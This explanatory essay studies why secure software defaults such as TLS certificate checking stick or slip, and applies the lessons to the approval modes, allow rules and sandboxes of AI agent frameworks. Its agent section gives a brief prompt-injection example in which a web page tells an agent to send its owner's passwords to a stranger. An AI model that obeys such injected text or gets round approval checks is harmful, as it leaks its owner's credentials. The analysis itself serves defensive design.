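# How secure defaults spread or fail in open-source software, and what this means for AI agent frameworks

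## What a default is and what it means for a secure one to succeed

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. Most people run software with the settings it ships with, so whoever picks the defaults decides how safe most installations are. Anyone may copy, change and pass on open-source code, so several parties can each set a program's defaults in turn, and none of them can order the others to use the same ones.

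An address that begins with "https" is meant to provide an encrypted connection to a server that has proved its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's name. In mid-2014, Python's built-in library encrypted the traffic but accepted any certificate unless the programmer turned on checking. When a program fetched a page from a bank, anyone in the right place on the network could therefore pose as the bank and alter what passed through, as Gaynor explained in *PEP 476* (2014), a formal proposal to Python's developers.

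OpenClaw, a recent open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer, has a similar arrangement. One of its tools runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can read, change or delete almost anything the owner can. According to the tool's documentation, *Exec tool*, as of late November 2026, commands run on the host machine without anyone's approval unless the owner chooses a stricter setting.

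A secure default denies or checks unless someone deliberately loosens it. Python's old setting and OpenClaw's present one don't meet this definition, although both programs offer the safer behaviour to users who look for it.

An opt-out lets people loosen a default, and opt-outs differ in how much they cover. Gaynor proposed that Python check certificates but let a programmer skip the check for a single connection by adding one argument to the call. The `--insecure` option in the command-line tool curl turns checking off for one run of the program. *PEP 493* (Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg, 2015) describes a configuration file that turns it off for everything that uses a machine's system copy of Python. Scope matters because a person who wants an opt-out often needs it for one problematic server, and a machine-wide switch also removes the check from every other connection.

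Projects that fear breaking old installations sometimes grant a legacy exemption, applying a new default only to new installations. Coghlan and colleagues recorded a design by the Linux distributor Red Hat that allowed for one. The company could later turn checking on for new installations without affecting those whose administrators had explicitly told Python to skip it. Under such an exemption, the oldest machines stay unprotected until someone replaces or reconfigures them.

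### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The reasoning behind secure defaults is older than either program. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, no one has access by default, and the mechanism identifies the conditions under which someone may have it.

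Saltzer and Schroeder favored denying access by default partly because the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and those objects are safer closed than open. They also argued that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, whereas one that forbids access tends to fail by letting someone in, which ordinary use may never reveal. Python's missing check went unnoticed in this way. Gaynor reported that many users, when asked, had not known about it and were shocked. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

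Least privilege, another of the eight principles, concerns how much access to grant once someone has decided to grant any. Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

In practice, both ideas can conflict with a third principle on the list, psychological acceptability, which requires a mechanism to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. A default so strict that people switch it off no longer protects them. Saltzer and Schroeder did not rank the principles but offered them as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

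### How a setting travels from project to operator

An open-source program usually goes from the upstream project, which writes it, to a distributor, which packages it with other software, often as part of an operating system. Someone may then build an image or template, a ready-made copy from which an organisation starts new machines. The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the program. Distributors and image authors are downstream of the project, and they can change the program's settings without the project's consent.

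Python's certificate check shows all of these parties at work:

- **Upstream:** Python's developers turned the check on in version 2.7.9.
- **Distributor:** Red Hat added the check to the older Python in its Enterprise Linux 7.2 but left it off unless an administrator opted in through a configuration file. One permitted value in that file, `platform_default`, hands the decision back to the distributor. In the sample code that Coghlan and colleagues published, it meant no checking, with the comment "For now :)".
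- **Image author:** Gaynor suggested that administrators of older networks could place an override in a start-up file within their organisation's standard installation, which would settle the matter for every machine they built from it.
- **Operator:** Anyone who starts a program under Python 2.7.12 or later in the 2.7 series can set the environment variable `PYTHONHTTPSVERIFY` to 0 and skip the check, without touching the program's code.

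Two people could thus run the same script on Python 2.7 on the same day with opposite defaults, even if neither had chosen a setting. Agent defaults can also differ between a project and a service that runs it. KiloClaw is a service that runs OpenClaw, and in May 2026 its documentation, Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, listed "deny" as the default for shell commands. OpenClaw's own *Exec approvals*, in the version for a release that month, said that shell commands required no approval by default.

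An ecosystem is fragmented when many independent projects and distributors do similar work and no one can impose a setting on all of them. By contrast, a company can change the default in its own product without any other project's agreement. Anthropic did this when it announced a new default for its coding agent across several subscription plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

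Even a fragmented ecosystem can have gatekeepers, parties whose refusal most users cannot avoid. Browsers, distributions and package registries, the central stores from which developers download libraries, can all be gatekeepers. They can also affect people who don't use them. Gaynor credited browsers' checks with the high share of web servers that had correct certificates, which made the same check practical for Python. He left e-mail out of his proposal because faulty and self-signed certificates were far more common there.

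### How an agent framework works

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework is the software that lets it act, through tools such as a shell, files, a browser or e-mail. The process is a loop:

1. The framework sends the model a task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a proposed tool call, for instance a shell command that deletes a folder.
3. The framework checks the proposal against its settings.
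4. If the settings permit the call, the framework runs it and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next step.

The model has no other route to the machine, so any dependable restriction has to sit in the framework or beneath it.

The framework first checks its capability grants, the settings that let an agent use a tool, a file area, a network destination or a credential such as a password. Saltzer and Schroeder used "capability" more strictly, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. Grants to agents are looser, and they overlap. For example, OpenClaw warns that disabling its file-writing tools does not make the shell read-only, since a shell command can also write files. An operator who wants least privilege therefore has to check what the remaining tools can reach, because counting the disabled ones does not show this.

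An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The glossary of 1975 already had a word for this kind of device, "prescript": a rule that makes room for human judgment before access. An allow rule is a stored instruction that lets matching actions run without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five ways to combine the two for shell commands on the host:

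| Mode | Command matches an allow rule | Command matches no allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Does not run | Does not run |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Does not run |
| `ask` | Runs | A person decides |
| `auto` | Runs | A reviewing model may allow it once, refuse it or pass it to a person |
| `full` | Runs | Runs |

Any mode but `full` would count as a secure default, though the protection in three of them depends on how broad the allow rules are. People often create these rules by answering prompts. In OpenClaw, a person can allow a command once, deny it or, in many cases, allow it always. Allowing it always creates a rule that, according to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, covers the exact command, with the same arguments, in the same directory. The limit to one directory was added only in release 2026.8.1.

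Allow rules can be much broader for tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other programs. OpenClaw's current *Exec approvals* describes a stored grant that covers one MCP tool on one server, whatever the arguments. If the tool publishes web pages, answering "always" once covers every page the agent later publishes with it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of a permission check. They were writing about schemes that save computing time, but an allow rule also remembers a result, in order to save human attention.

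A sandbox limits what a program can reach. It is enforced by the operating system or by a container, a partly isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. Unlike a prompt, which controls whether a command runs, a sandbox limits the harm a running command can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. OpenClaw offers sandboxing but leaves it off by default.

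These controls guard against the model's own errors and against prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. Suppose an agent is summarising a web page that tells it to send its owner's passwords to a stranger. If the model complies, the framework cannot distinguish the resulting tool call from any other, and in `full` mode the call runs. Prompt injection can also mislead a model that reviews commands. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the blog post that introduced `auto` mode, says the developers instruct the reviewer to treat the command and everything in it as untrusted data.

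### Shipped, kept, shared

A secure default can succeed in one sense and fail in another. It is shipped when a project turns it on for everyone who doesn't change the setting, kept when operators leave it on, and shared when comparable projects adopt it too.

Building a secure feature is not the same as shipping it as the default. OpenClaw's developers built `auto` mode and recommend it for coding agents, but in OpenClaw's announcement they declined to make it the default, citing operator choice as their guiding principle. The mode therefore fails this test, regardless of how good it is.

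In 2014, the popular Python library requests already checked certificates by default, but Python's built-in library did not. Gaynor cited the popularity of requests as evidence that the check was not a great burden. Even after upstream Python shipped the check, many Red Hat users never received it as a default.

Approval prompts can stay enabled without providing much protection. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as asking by default before it ran commands or modified files. It also described approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, and a flag named `--dangerously-skip-permissions` that disables all the prompts. An operator who adds the flag has not kept the default. Someone who approves everything, or who has stored so many allow rules that few prompts appear, is harder to classify, because the setting is unchanged but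 much of its protection is gone. Counting unchanged settings can therefore overstate how well a default is working.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Code and documentation can show whether a project ships a default and whether several projects share it. Code is more reliable, because documentation records what someone believed the program did when they wrote it, and it goes out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* supersedes the company's account from March. It lists `auto` mode, in which a second model reviews actions, as the starting mode for terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Any statement about a default therefore needs a version or a date.

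Neither source shows what operators do after installation. That requires field data, such as usage logs or collections of real configuration files, but the sample may cover only one company's customers or only people who publish their files. Experiments and interviews can explain the behaviour, for example by testing whether people spot a dangerous request, but study participants have less at risk than operators working with real files.

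Theory suggests why people stay with defaults and why projects hesitate to change them, but not how strong those reasons are in a given case. Case histories show the order of events and who had the power to act. There are few of them, and in each one several things changed at once, so they are only weak evidence about causes. Legal texts and standards documents establish who may demand a secure default and from whom, but checking whether anyone complies requires code and field data.

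## Theory: why people keep defaults and why projects hesitate to change them

Most research on defaults concerns pensions, organ donation and shopping rather than software. It shows that people often keep the option they start with, but they keep some defaults much more often than others.

### How strongly defaults hold

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who received an option unless they declined it with people who received it only if they asked. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

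The results varied widely around that average. Forty-six were positive, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default significantly reduced uptake. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular default.

To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues looked at three mechanisms. People may read a default as advice (endorsement), treat it as something they already have (endowment) or stay with it because switching takes effort (ease). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design triggered each mechanism. Defaults tended to have larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment, but not in those rated higher for ease. The researchers warned against reading much into the result for ease, because few of the studies varied the effort of opting out. That effort does vary in real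 policies. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. It also varies in software, from adding one word to rewriting a configuration, so effort may matter more there than these studies could detect.

A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues of more than 200 studies of "nudges", which change how choices are presented without removing any, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but later critics doubted that the effects were this large. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data to allow for journals' preference for positive results, and the average fell to 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43, which is too wide to settle whether these nudges work. *The Effectiveness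 of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes a comparison that avoids the problem of unpublished failures. In 126 trials by two large American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic papers.

Those trials covered all kinds of nudges, however, and defaults seem to be among the stronger ones. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) shared the general scepticism but named defaults as an exception. They based that exception on the 2019 meta-analysis, so it is not independent support. A separate analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), found an average of 0.58 across 14 default effects, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably do change behaviour, but a new one may well have an effect smaller than 27 points.

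Even a default that most people accept can achieve less than it first appears to. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is the standard success story. In one study cited by Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, it nearly doubled participation among new employees, to over 85%. But Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked savings for longer and found that employees often left their firms and withdrew much of what they had saved. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.2% reported in InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

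### Slippery defaults

Willis, a legal scholar, calls a default "sticky" if more people stay with it than would have chosen it otherwise, and "slippery" if fewer people stay with it than its designers intended. Her main example of a slippery default is a 2010 American bank overdraft rule that regulators modelled on automatic pension enrolment. It barred banks from charging for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service.

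Banks earned a lot from these fees, and many tried to get that agreement. By the end of 2010, 15% of all accounts in a sample of large banks had opted out of the protection. The figure was 45% among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the group regulators most wanted to protect.

According to Willis, the banks let customers opt out by pressing a button on a cash machine, telephoned people who often overdrew, and made online customers respond to a screen before they could reach their accounts. In one survey, almost half of those who opted out did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, 60% said they had wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

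From this and other cases, Willis concludes that protective defaults will not hold when a motivated firm opposes them and can reach the people concerned, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Confusion usually helps a default, since people who don't understand their options tend to leave things alone. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) explain in *Rethinking Nudge* that confusion can also weaken a default, because when it is hard to learn about the options, some people opt out without knowing what they are giving up.

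Some software developers have a similar motive and means to get users to change a default. For example, a developer whose plug-in fails under strict settings can include a line in the installation instructions that turns those settings off. Many users will paste it without asking what else it does.

Approval prompts can also make a default slippery, even when no outside party is pushing people to opt out. Willis lists invisibility as one reason people stay in a default, since they can't reject a choice they never notice. Users don't notice a successful certificate check, but every approval prompt interrupts them. Operators can stop these interruptions by opting out, like the bank customers who opted out to stop the calls.

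### When an operator keeps a default

A simple rule describes the operator's side of this: an operator keeps a default while its daily cost is below the loss they believe it prevents each day. Over a year, the operator keeps it if

*n × t × d × w < p × L*

where *n* is the number of prompts a day, *t* the time each one takes in hours, *d* the number of working days and *w* the value of an hour. On the other side, *p* is the yearly chance of a loss that the operator believes the default removes, and *L* is the size of that loss.

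If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each prompt takes 10 seconds, the operator spends about 17 minutes a day on prompts, or 69 hours over 250 working days. If the operator believes the prompts remove a 1% yearly chance of losing $5,000, the expected saving is $50 a year. Keeping the prompts then makes sense only if the operator values an hour of their time at less than 72 cents.

If a sandbox makes 84% of the prompts unnecessary, the remaining 16 a day take about 11 hours a year, and the break-even value of an hour rises to $4.50. That is a large improvement, but it would change few people's decisions. An operator who values an hour at $50 would still accept only one or two prompts a day.

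The answer can change when others bear part of the loss. Suppose the same incident would also cost other people $95,000, perhaps because customers' records leak. The total expected loss is then $1,000 a year, but the operator bears only $50 of it.

| Prompts a day | Yearly cost at $50 an hour | Operator's own expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Worth keeping for the operator? | Worth keeping overall? |
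|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,472 | $50 | $1,000 | No | No |
| 16 | $556 | $50 | $1,000 | No | Yes |

At 100 prompts a day, the default costs more than it saves, even when everyone's losses are counted. At 16, it leaves everyone combined $444 a year better off but the operator $506 worse off, so the operator has good reason to remove it. Making the operator liable for the full $100,000 would give it reason to keep the default at 16 prompts a day, but not at 100.

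An operator's estimate of the risk matters as much as liability. An operator who thought the yearly chance of losing $5,000 was 20% rather than 1% would keep the 16 prompts even if they weren't liable for others' losses. Someone who has never had an incident may greatly underestimate that chance.

An operator can also save time without changing a setting, by approving each request in one second instead of ten. The 100 prompts then take only 7 hours a year, so the rule can explain approval fatigue as well as opting out.

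Its main omission is inertia. Many people never do this calculation, and they may keep a default even when the calculation would favor changing it. This is more likely with a setting they saw once, during installation, than with one that interrupts them 100 times a day.

### The maintainers' game

The people who maintain a project face a different problem, because their best choice depends on what rival projects do. Imagine two similar projects, A and B, that both ship a loose default. Tightening it brings a project benefits worth 3, such as fewer incidents and a better reputation, and costs it 2 in broken installations and complaints. If only one project tightens, it also loses users worth 2 to the other. These numbers are invented, but they give the following payoffs:

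| | B tightens | B stays loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A tightens** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **A stays loose** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Each project is better off staying loose whatever the other does, so both stay loose and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tightened. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to tighten won't last by itself, since each project gains by breaking it. If a gatekeeper imposed a penalty greater than 1 on any loose project, tightening would be the better choice in every case.

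The problem becomes easier if most users who abandon a strict project go somewhere other than its rival, so that the rival gains only 0.5. Each project then prefers to tighten its defaults if the other does too, and agreeing on a shared date may be enough to get both to change. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether users leave and where they go. The popularity of the requests library suggests that they may not leave.

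Legacy exemptions also make sense in this game. If an exemption cut the loss from breakage from 2 to 0.5, a project could gain by tightening its default alone, provided the benefit stayed above 2.5. The benefit might not stay that high, because existing installations would remain exposed.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models a similar problem among users of a network. In the model, each user adopts a security technology only once its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows as others adopt it. If early adopters would lose out, nobody starts, even though many would gain if they all adopted it together. Once enough users have adopted it, adoption continues without help.

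The trap is worse for technologies that prove who sent a message. As long as some honest senders provide no proof, a recipient must either accept messages without proof, which defeats the purpose, or reject them and lose contact with those senders. A program that checks certificates has to make the same choice whenever it connects to a legitimate server whose certificate is faulty.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) list six ways out. Two RFCs, documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice, add practical detail. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba 2008) recommends that the benefits of a change outweigh the burden for every organisation that has to make it. It also favours changes that benefit early adopters before anyone else has moved, and reports that good technical design has little influence on initial success. *Planning for Protocol Adoption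 and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170, Thaler 2017) suggests that when rivals fear losing customers to each other, an outside body persuade them to move at about the same time. The table lists the six ways out with examples from the 2006 paper and RFC 8170.

| Way out | How it changes the choice | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for everyone | Penalises anyone who refuses | Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, the newer internet addressing system | Little effect on deployment |
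| Mandate for some | Pushes enough users past the tipping point | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS | Merchants complied, but most other sites had not followed by 2006 |
| Bundling | Adds a benefit that early adopters want | Designers built IPsec, an encryption standard, into IPv6 | IPv6 itself spread slowly |
| Adoption within one group | Lets a large organisation benefit alone | Organisations moved their own machines to SSH, a secure way to control remote computers | Widespread adoption |
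| Coordination | Removes the risk of moving first | Competitors enabled IPv6 together at World IPv6 Launch | Increased deployment |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost | South Korea and Japan gave tax incentives for IPv6 | Little effect on deployment |

SSH also had the advantage of working much like the commands it replaced. The IPv6 launch followed a one-day trial in which competing companies switched IPv6 on together and planned to switch it off that night. Some found no problems and left it on. Thaler credits much of the launch's success to the Internet Society, the non-profit that brought the competitors together.

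Thaler also describes a default that spread without a mandate. Explicit Congestion Notification lets network equipment signal congestion without discarding data, but early versions crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began using it when another machine requested it, but not requesting it themselves, which carried almost no risk of breakage. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

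None of these approaches is certain to work. Ozment and Schechter's main case was DNSSEC, which lets computers check that domain name records are authentic. Nineteen years after their paper, Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* that DNSSEC was still not widely used.

Unlike a protocol, which usually needs support at both ends of a connection, a sandbox protects its operator even if nobody else has one. Breakage and competition are therefore more likely to hold back defaults of this kind than a lack of other adopters is.

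### Predictions

If these accounts are right, a safe default should last under four conditions:

1. **Compliance is cheap.** Operators should keep silent checks more often than checks that interrupt them. If they keep both equally often, the decision rule is wrong or inertia outweighs it.
2. **A gatekeeper enforces it.** Projects should adopt the default sooner where refusal would cost them access to users. A gatekeeper that people can easily avoid should have little effect.
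3. **Opt-outs are narrow.** If 80 of an operator's 100 daily prompts concern one harmless command, a rule for that command removes most of the cost and leaves the other checks in place. With only a machine-wide switch, the same annoyance could end all of them.
4. **Rivals move together.** Projects that tighten at about the same time should reverse the change less often than a project that tightens alone. A lone project that keeps its users would count against this.

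The share of risky actions that the software still checks is a better test of the third prediction than the number of operators who have made an exception. Easy, narrow exemptions may lead more operators to opt out of some checks while keeping more risky actions checked overall.

Some of these conditions tend to occur together. For example, a gatekeeper's deadline also makes rivals move at the same time, so a success after such a deadline supports the predictions about both conditions.

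Theory also doesn't establish how many agent users opt out, or how many users a stricter project would lose. An opt-out alone doesn't show whether the operator made a mistake. The person in the example who removes 100 daily prompts to save 69 hours may be acting sensibly, but a bank customer who opts out to avoid an imaginary fee is making a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each person believed and what the default would have prevented.

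## Case history: checking TLS certificates

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which older sources call SSL, is the protocol behind "https" addresses. A successful certificate check is silent and takes almost no time, so if defaults last better when they are easy to comply with, checking certificates by default should have lasted well. Projects adopted this default at different times from 2002 onwards and under different pressures, so their experiences can be compared.

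### Two checks, and what happens without them

When a program (the client) opens a TLS connection, it receives the server's certificate and must check two things. First, the certificate must lead back to an authority the client trusts. Each certificate carries its issuer's signature, and the client follows these signatures until it reaches a root authority on its own list, the trust store. Second, the certificate must contain the host name the client asked for, such as `bank.example`.

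An attacker who runs a Wi-Fi access point or tampers with the system that turns names into network addresses can send the client to the wrong machine. If the client doesn't check the chain of signatures, the attacker can write a certificate for `bank.example` and sign it themselves. If the client checks the chain but not the name, the attacker can present a genuine certificate for a domain they own. In both cases the client encrypts the user's password and sends it to the attacker, who can forward everything to the real bank so that nothing looks wrong.

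In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) tested how non-browser software handled this attack. They diverted connections to their own server, which offered three certificates: a self-signed one with the right name, a self-signed one with the wrong name, and a genuine one for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. When a program accepted any of them, the researchers examined its code to find out why.

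Chase's Android banking app failed the test, as did a Java library for Amazon's cloud service and several libraries that online shops used to send card details to PayPal and Amazon. The researchers picked the programs themselves, so their results don't give a failure rate for software in general.

Most of these programs relied on TLS libraries that worked correctly but were hard to use. OpenSSL, for example, checked the certificate chain but left checking the host name to the application, and it reported some failures only to programs that called a second function. Trillian, an instant messenger, never called it. Java's lower-level interface skipped the host name check without any error if one field was empty, and version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a popular library built on that interface, didn't add a check. Its developers fixed this in version 4. Years later, other packages still shipped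 version 3.1, and every application that used them for its connections remained open to attack.

The most instructive failure involved libcurl, the library version of the command-line tool curl, which had two settings with similar names. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controlled the chain check and took true or false. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controlled the name check and took a number: 0 for no check, 1 to confirm only that the certificate contained some name, and 2, the default, to confirm that the name matched. Amazon's payment library for PHP set `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to `true`, which PHP converted to 1, so libcurl did not check that the name matched.

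PayPal made the same mistake while repairing an earlier one. Its library had switched both checks off, and in April 2012 its developers set both options to "true". If they had deleted the two lines instead, libcurl's defaults would have protected every shop that used PayPal's library.

### curl's early switch

curl had supported encrypted connections since 1998 without checking certificates by default. In August 2002, a contributor named Cris Bailiff argued on the project's mailing list that users should have to disable security measures deliberately, because "they almost never choose to specifically enable them". Stenberg (2002), in *those SSL certificates*, replied that he was slowly coming round to this view. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, posted a draft error message that explained why an unchecked connection was unsafe and told the user how to allow one anyway.

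The new default arrived in version 7.10 that October. According to curl's 2002 change log, the project also began installing a bundle of trusted authorities' certificates with the software. Without this bundle, the check would have rejected every server. Curl's notice to users explained that anyone who connected to servers with certificates from those authorities would see no difference.

curl made this change on its own, and the default has stayed on ever since. That counts against the prediction that a project tightening alone is more likely to reverse course. Programmers who build on libcurl can still turn the check off, however, and many have.

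Georgiev's team and Stenberg disagreed about why. Georgiev and colleagues called the libcurl interface "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list message about their paper, Stenberg (2012) traced the complaint to the one option that takes three values. Two months later, his project made the value 1 return an error and leave the existing setting unchanged. In 2019 it made 1 do the same as 2, so PayPal's mistake would now be harmless.

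In the blog post *disabling cert checks* (2025), Stenberg searched GitHub for the line that sets `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` to `FALSE`. He found about 140,000 matching repositories, and a search for the same option set to 0 produced 153,000 more matches. Some were legitimate, such as programs that skipped the check only under certain conditions or compared the certificate with a stored copy instead. But when he skimmed the results, he found many that simply disabled the check.

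That option has always been a true-or-false setting, so the confusing number can't explain these cases. Most of the programmers who wrote `FALSE` presumably meant to turn the check off. Georgiev and colleagues had also found evidence of deliberate disabling, including forum posts in which developers thanked each other for the instructions. A clearer interface prevents accidents like PayPal's but does little to stop people who want to disable the check.

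Stenberg's search can't show how common disabling is, because it doesn't count the programs that use libcurl and leave the check alone. It also doesn't separate code written by people from code written by language models. But the problem does extend beyond abandoned hobby projects. Vulnerability reports from 2024 described disabled checks in Google's Nest devices and in Collabora Online, an office suite.

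One reader of the post gave a reason for disabling certificate checking. The reader's employer made a device with no trust store and no way to add one, and the device had to connect to servers whose certificates listed only their public addresses. Both checks would have failed every time. The company had just added a way to upload a certificate, but customers would have to opt in to checking.

### Python changes its default

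A user called david (2010) asked Python's developers to enforce certificate checks by default four years before they did so. Until then, they relied on warnings in the documentation. By 2012, the page for one of Python's web modules carried a warning in a bright pink box, but Georgiev and colleagues found that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was using a closely related module to connect to PayPal. In November 2013, Heimes (2013) wrote on Python's bug tracker that the missing check still surprised developers, and proposed a bigger warning on more pages.

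In August 2014, Gaynor proposed changing the default instead. He argued that users were unaware of the problem, and cited eleven entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for applications that had failed to make up for Python's missing check. Each flaw had to be found and fixed separately, while a change in Python could fix all such applications at once. He rejected the objection that this would break working programs, arguing that the affected connections were already failing silently, because an "https" address implies that the certificate will be checked.

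Gaynor also pointed to two libraries that already checked certificates, Twisted and requests. Twisted, a networking library, was the better comparison because it had changed the behaviour of software already in use, and Gaynor reported almost no opposition to the switch. The popularity of requests was weaker evidence. In the debate on the proposal, Nick Coghlan, a Python core developer, observed that a new project can choose strict defaults because people who can't accept them never start using it. He added that most corporate users had probably never heard of requests.

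Another participant in the discussion of Gaynor's first draft had surveyed services that send automated messages to web addresses, and found that the change would affect only about 7% of the "https" addresses. Those addresses were on the public internet, but the developers worried more about private company networks. Coghlan said bad certificates accumulate there when management orders everyone to use "https" without setting up an internal certificate authority. Staff then find instructions online, create self-signed certificates and tell colleagues to click through the browser's warning. Other developers mentioned network equipment that ships with a self-signed certificate, sometimes one that has expired. An administrator can add a self-signed certificate to the trust store, but that doesn't help once the certificate has expired.

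The developers also disagreed about how to make the change. Marc-André Lemburg wanted one release that only warned, then another that refused the connection. He also wanted a switch to turn off checking without editing code. Antoine Pitrou opposed any new switch because it would make it harder to tell which programs were checking. Coghlan thought a global off switch should be an "absolute last resort", since people would use it and carry on as before.

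Python introduced the check without a warning period or a new switch. Gaynor's draft had covered only Python 3, and in it he called a change in a maintenance release of Python 2 unreasonable. The final proposal also covered Python 2.7, which most of the affected companies were probably running.

Python also needed a list of trusted authorities. curl had installed its own, and Python's developers considered shipping the one that Mozilla maintains. They chose the operating system's trust store for three reasons:

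- With their own list, they would have had to publish a new Python release every time an authority's certificate was revoked.
- Linux distributors would have removed the list and substituted their own, so the same program would have trusted different authorities on different systems.
- A company could add its internal authority to the system's store once, and Python would then accept it along with everything else on that machine.

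As the second reason shows, the developers couldn't stop distributors from changing the list, so they chose a design that gave distributors less reason to change it. But this design makes one kind of exception broader than necessary. If someone adds a certificate authority for one internal server, every program that uses the store will accept that authority's certificates for any site.

### Mail is still an exception

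Gaynor had left mail out because mail servers had faulty certificates. But he noted that the problem already seemed to be easing for SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, and suggested that Python's developers review the exception later.

Python's developers have not removed the unchecked setting. A contributor called kousu (2021) pointed out that Python's module for reading mail still used it seven years after the proposal. *Testing TLS validation in smtplib with smtps-proxy* (2026) explains that programmers who send mail with Python's built-in module still have to turn on the check themselves. The documentation strongly recommends doing so.

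Few programmers seem to follow that advice. *Enable TLS certificate validation by default for SMTP/IMAP/FTP/POP/NNTP protocols*, a request on Python's issue tracker, includes a comment that "almost nobody" supplies the setting, citing code searches that found several prominent projects omitting it. The 2026 article lists two vulnerability records from that year for Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data jobs. The code checker precli now has a rule for the mistake, *Improper Certificate Validation Using smtplib*. Python's mail users therefore rely on a documented recommendation and on fixes to individual applications, as its web users did before 2014.

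### Distributors delay the check

Administrators who wanted the other fixes in Python 2.7.9, released in December 2014, also had to accept the new certificate check. Coghlan and colleagues described this as a "non-trivial barrier to adoption", which meant that a security improvement gave some people a reason not to update.

Their 2015 proposal separated the two decisions. A year earlier, two of its three authors, Coghlan and Lemburg, had disagreed about a switch. Coghlan now supported one because he thought distributors would build their own switches anyway, and that an agreed design was better than many incompatible ones.

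Red Hat's actions supported Coghlan's argument. In *Request for pronouncement on PEP 493* (Coghlan, 2015), he acknowledged that the company had released a test version containing the design before Python's developers had ruled on it, and that this looked like a fait accompli. Python's developers could make distributors' changes more consistent by approving a design, but they could not prevent distributors from making changes.

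The proposal told distributors not to leave the check off in any Python that called itself 2.7.9 or later, because users would reasonably expect such a version to check. It also kept the new switches out of Python 3, because the environment variable gave an attacker who controlled a program's environment a new way to disable the check, and because most programs that nobody could update were expected to be written for Python 2. Anyone moving to Python 3 therefore lost the machine-wide switch, although a programmer could still skip the check in code.

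In *Certificate verification in Python standard library HTTP clients*, Red Hat recorded when each of its versions of Python changed:

| Red Hat's version of Python | Check available | Check on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Python 2.7 in Enterprise Linux 7 | 2015 (release 7.2) | August 2017 (release 7.4) |
| Add-on package of Python 2.7 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Add-on package of Python 3.4 | 2015 | 2015, from its first release |
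| Add-on package of Python 3.3 | Never | Never |

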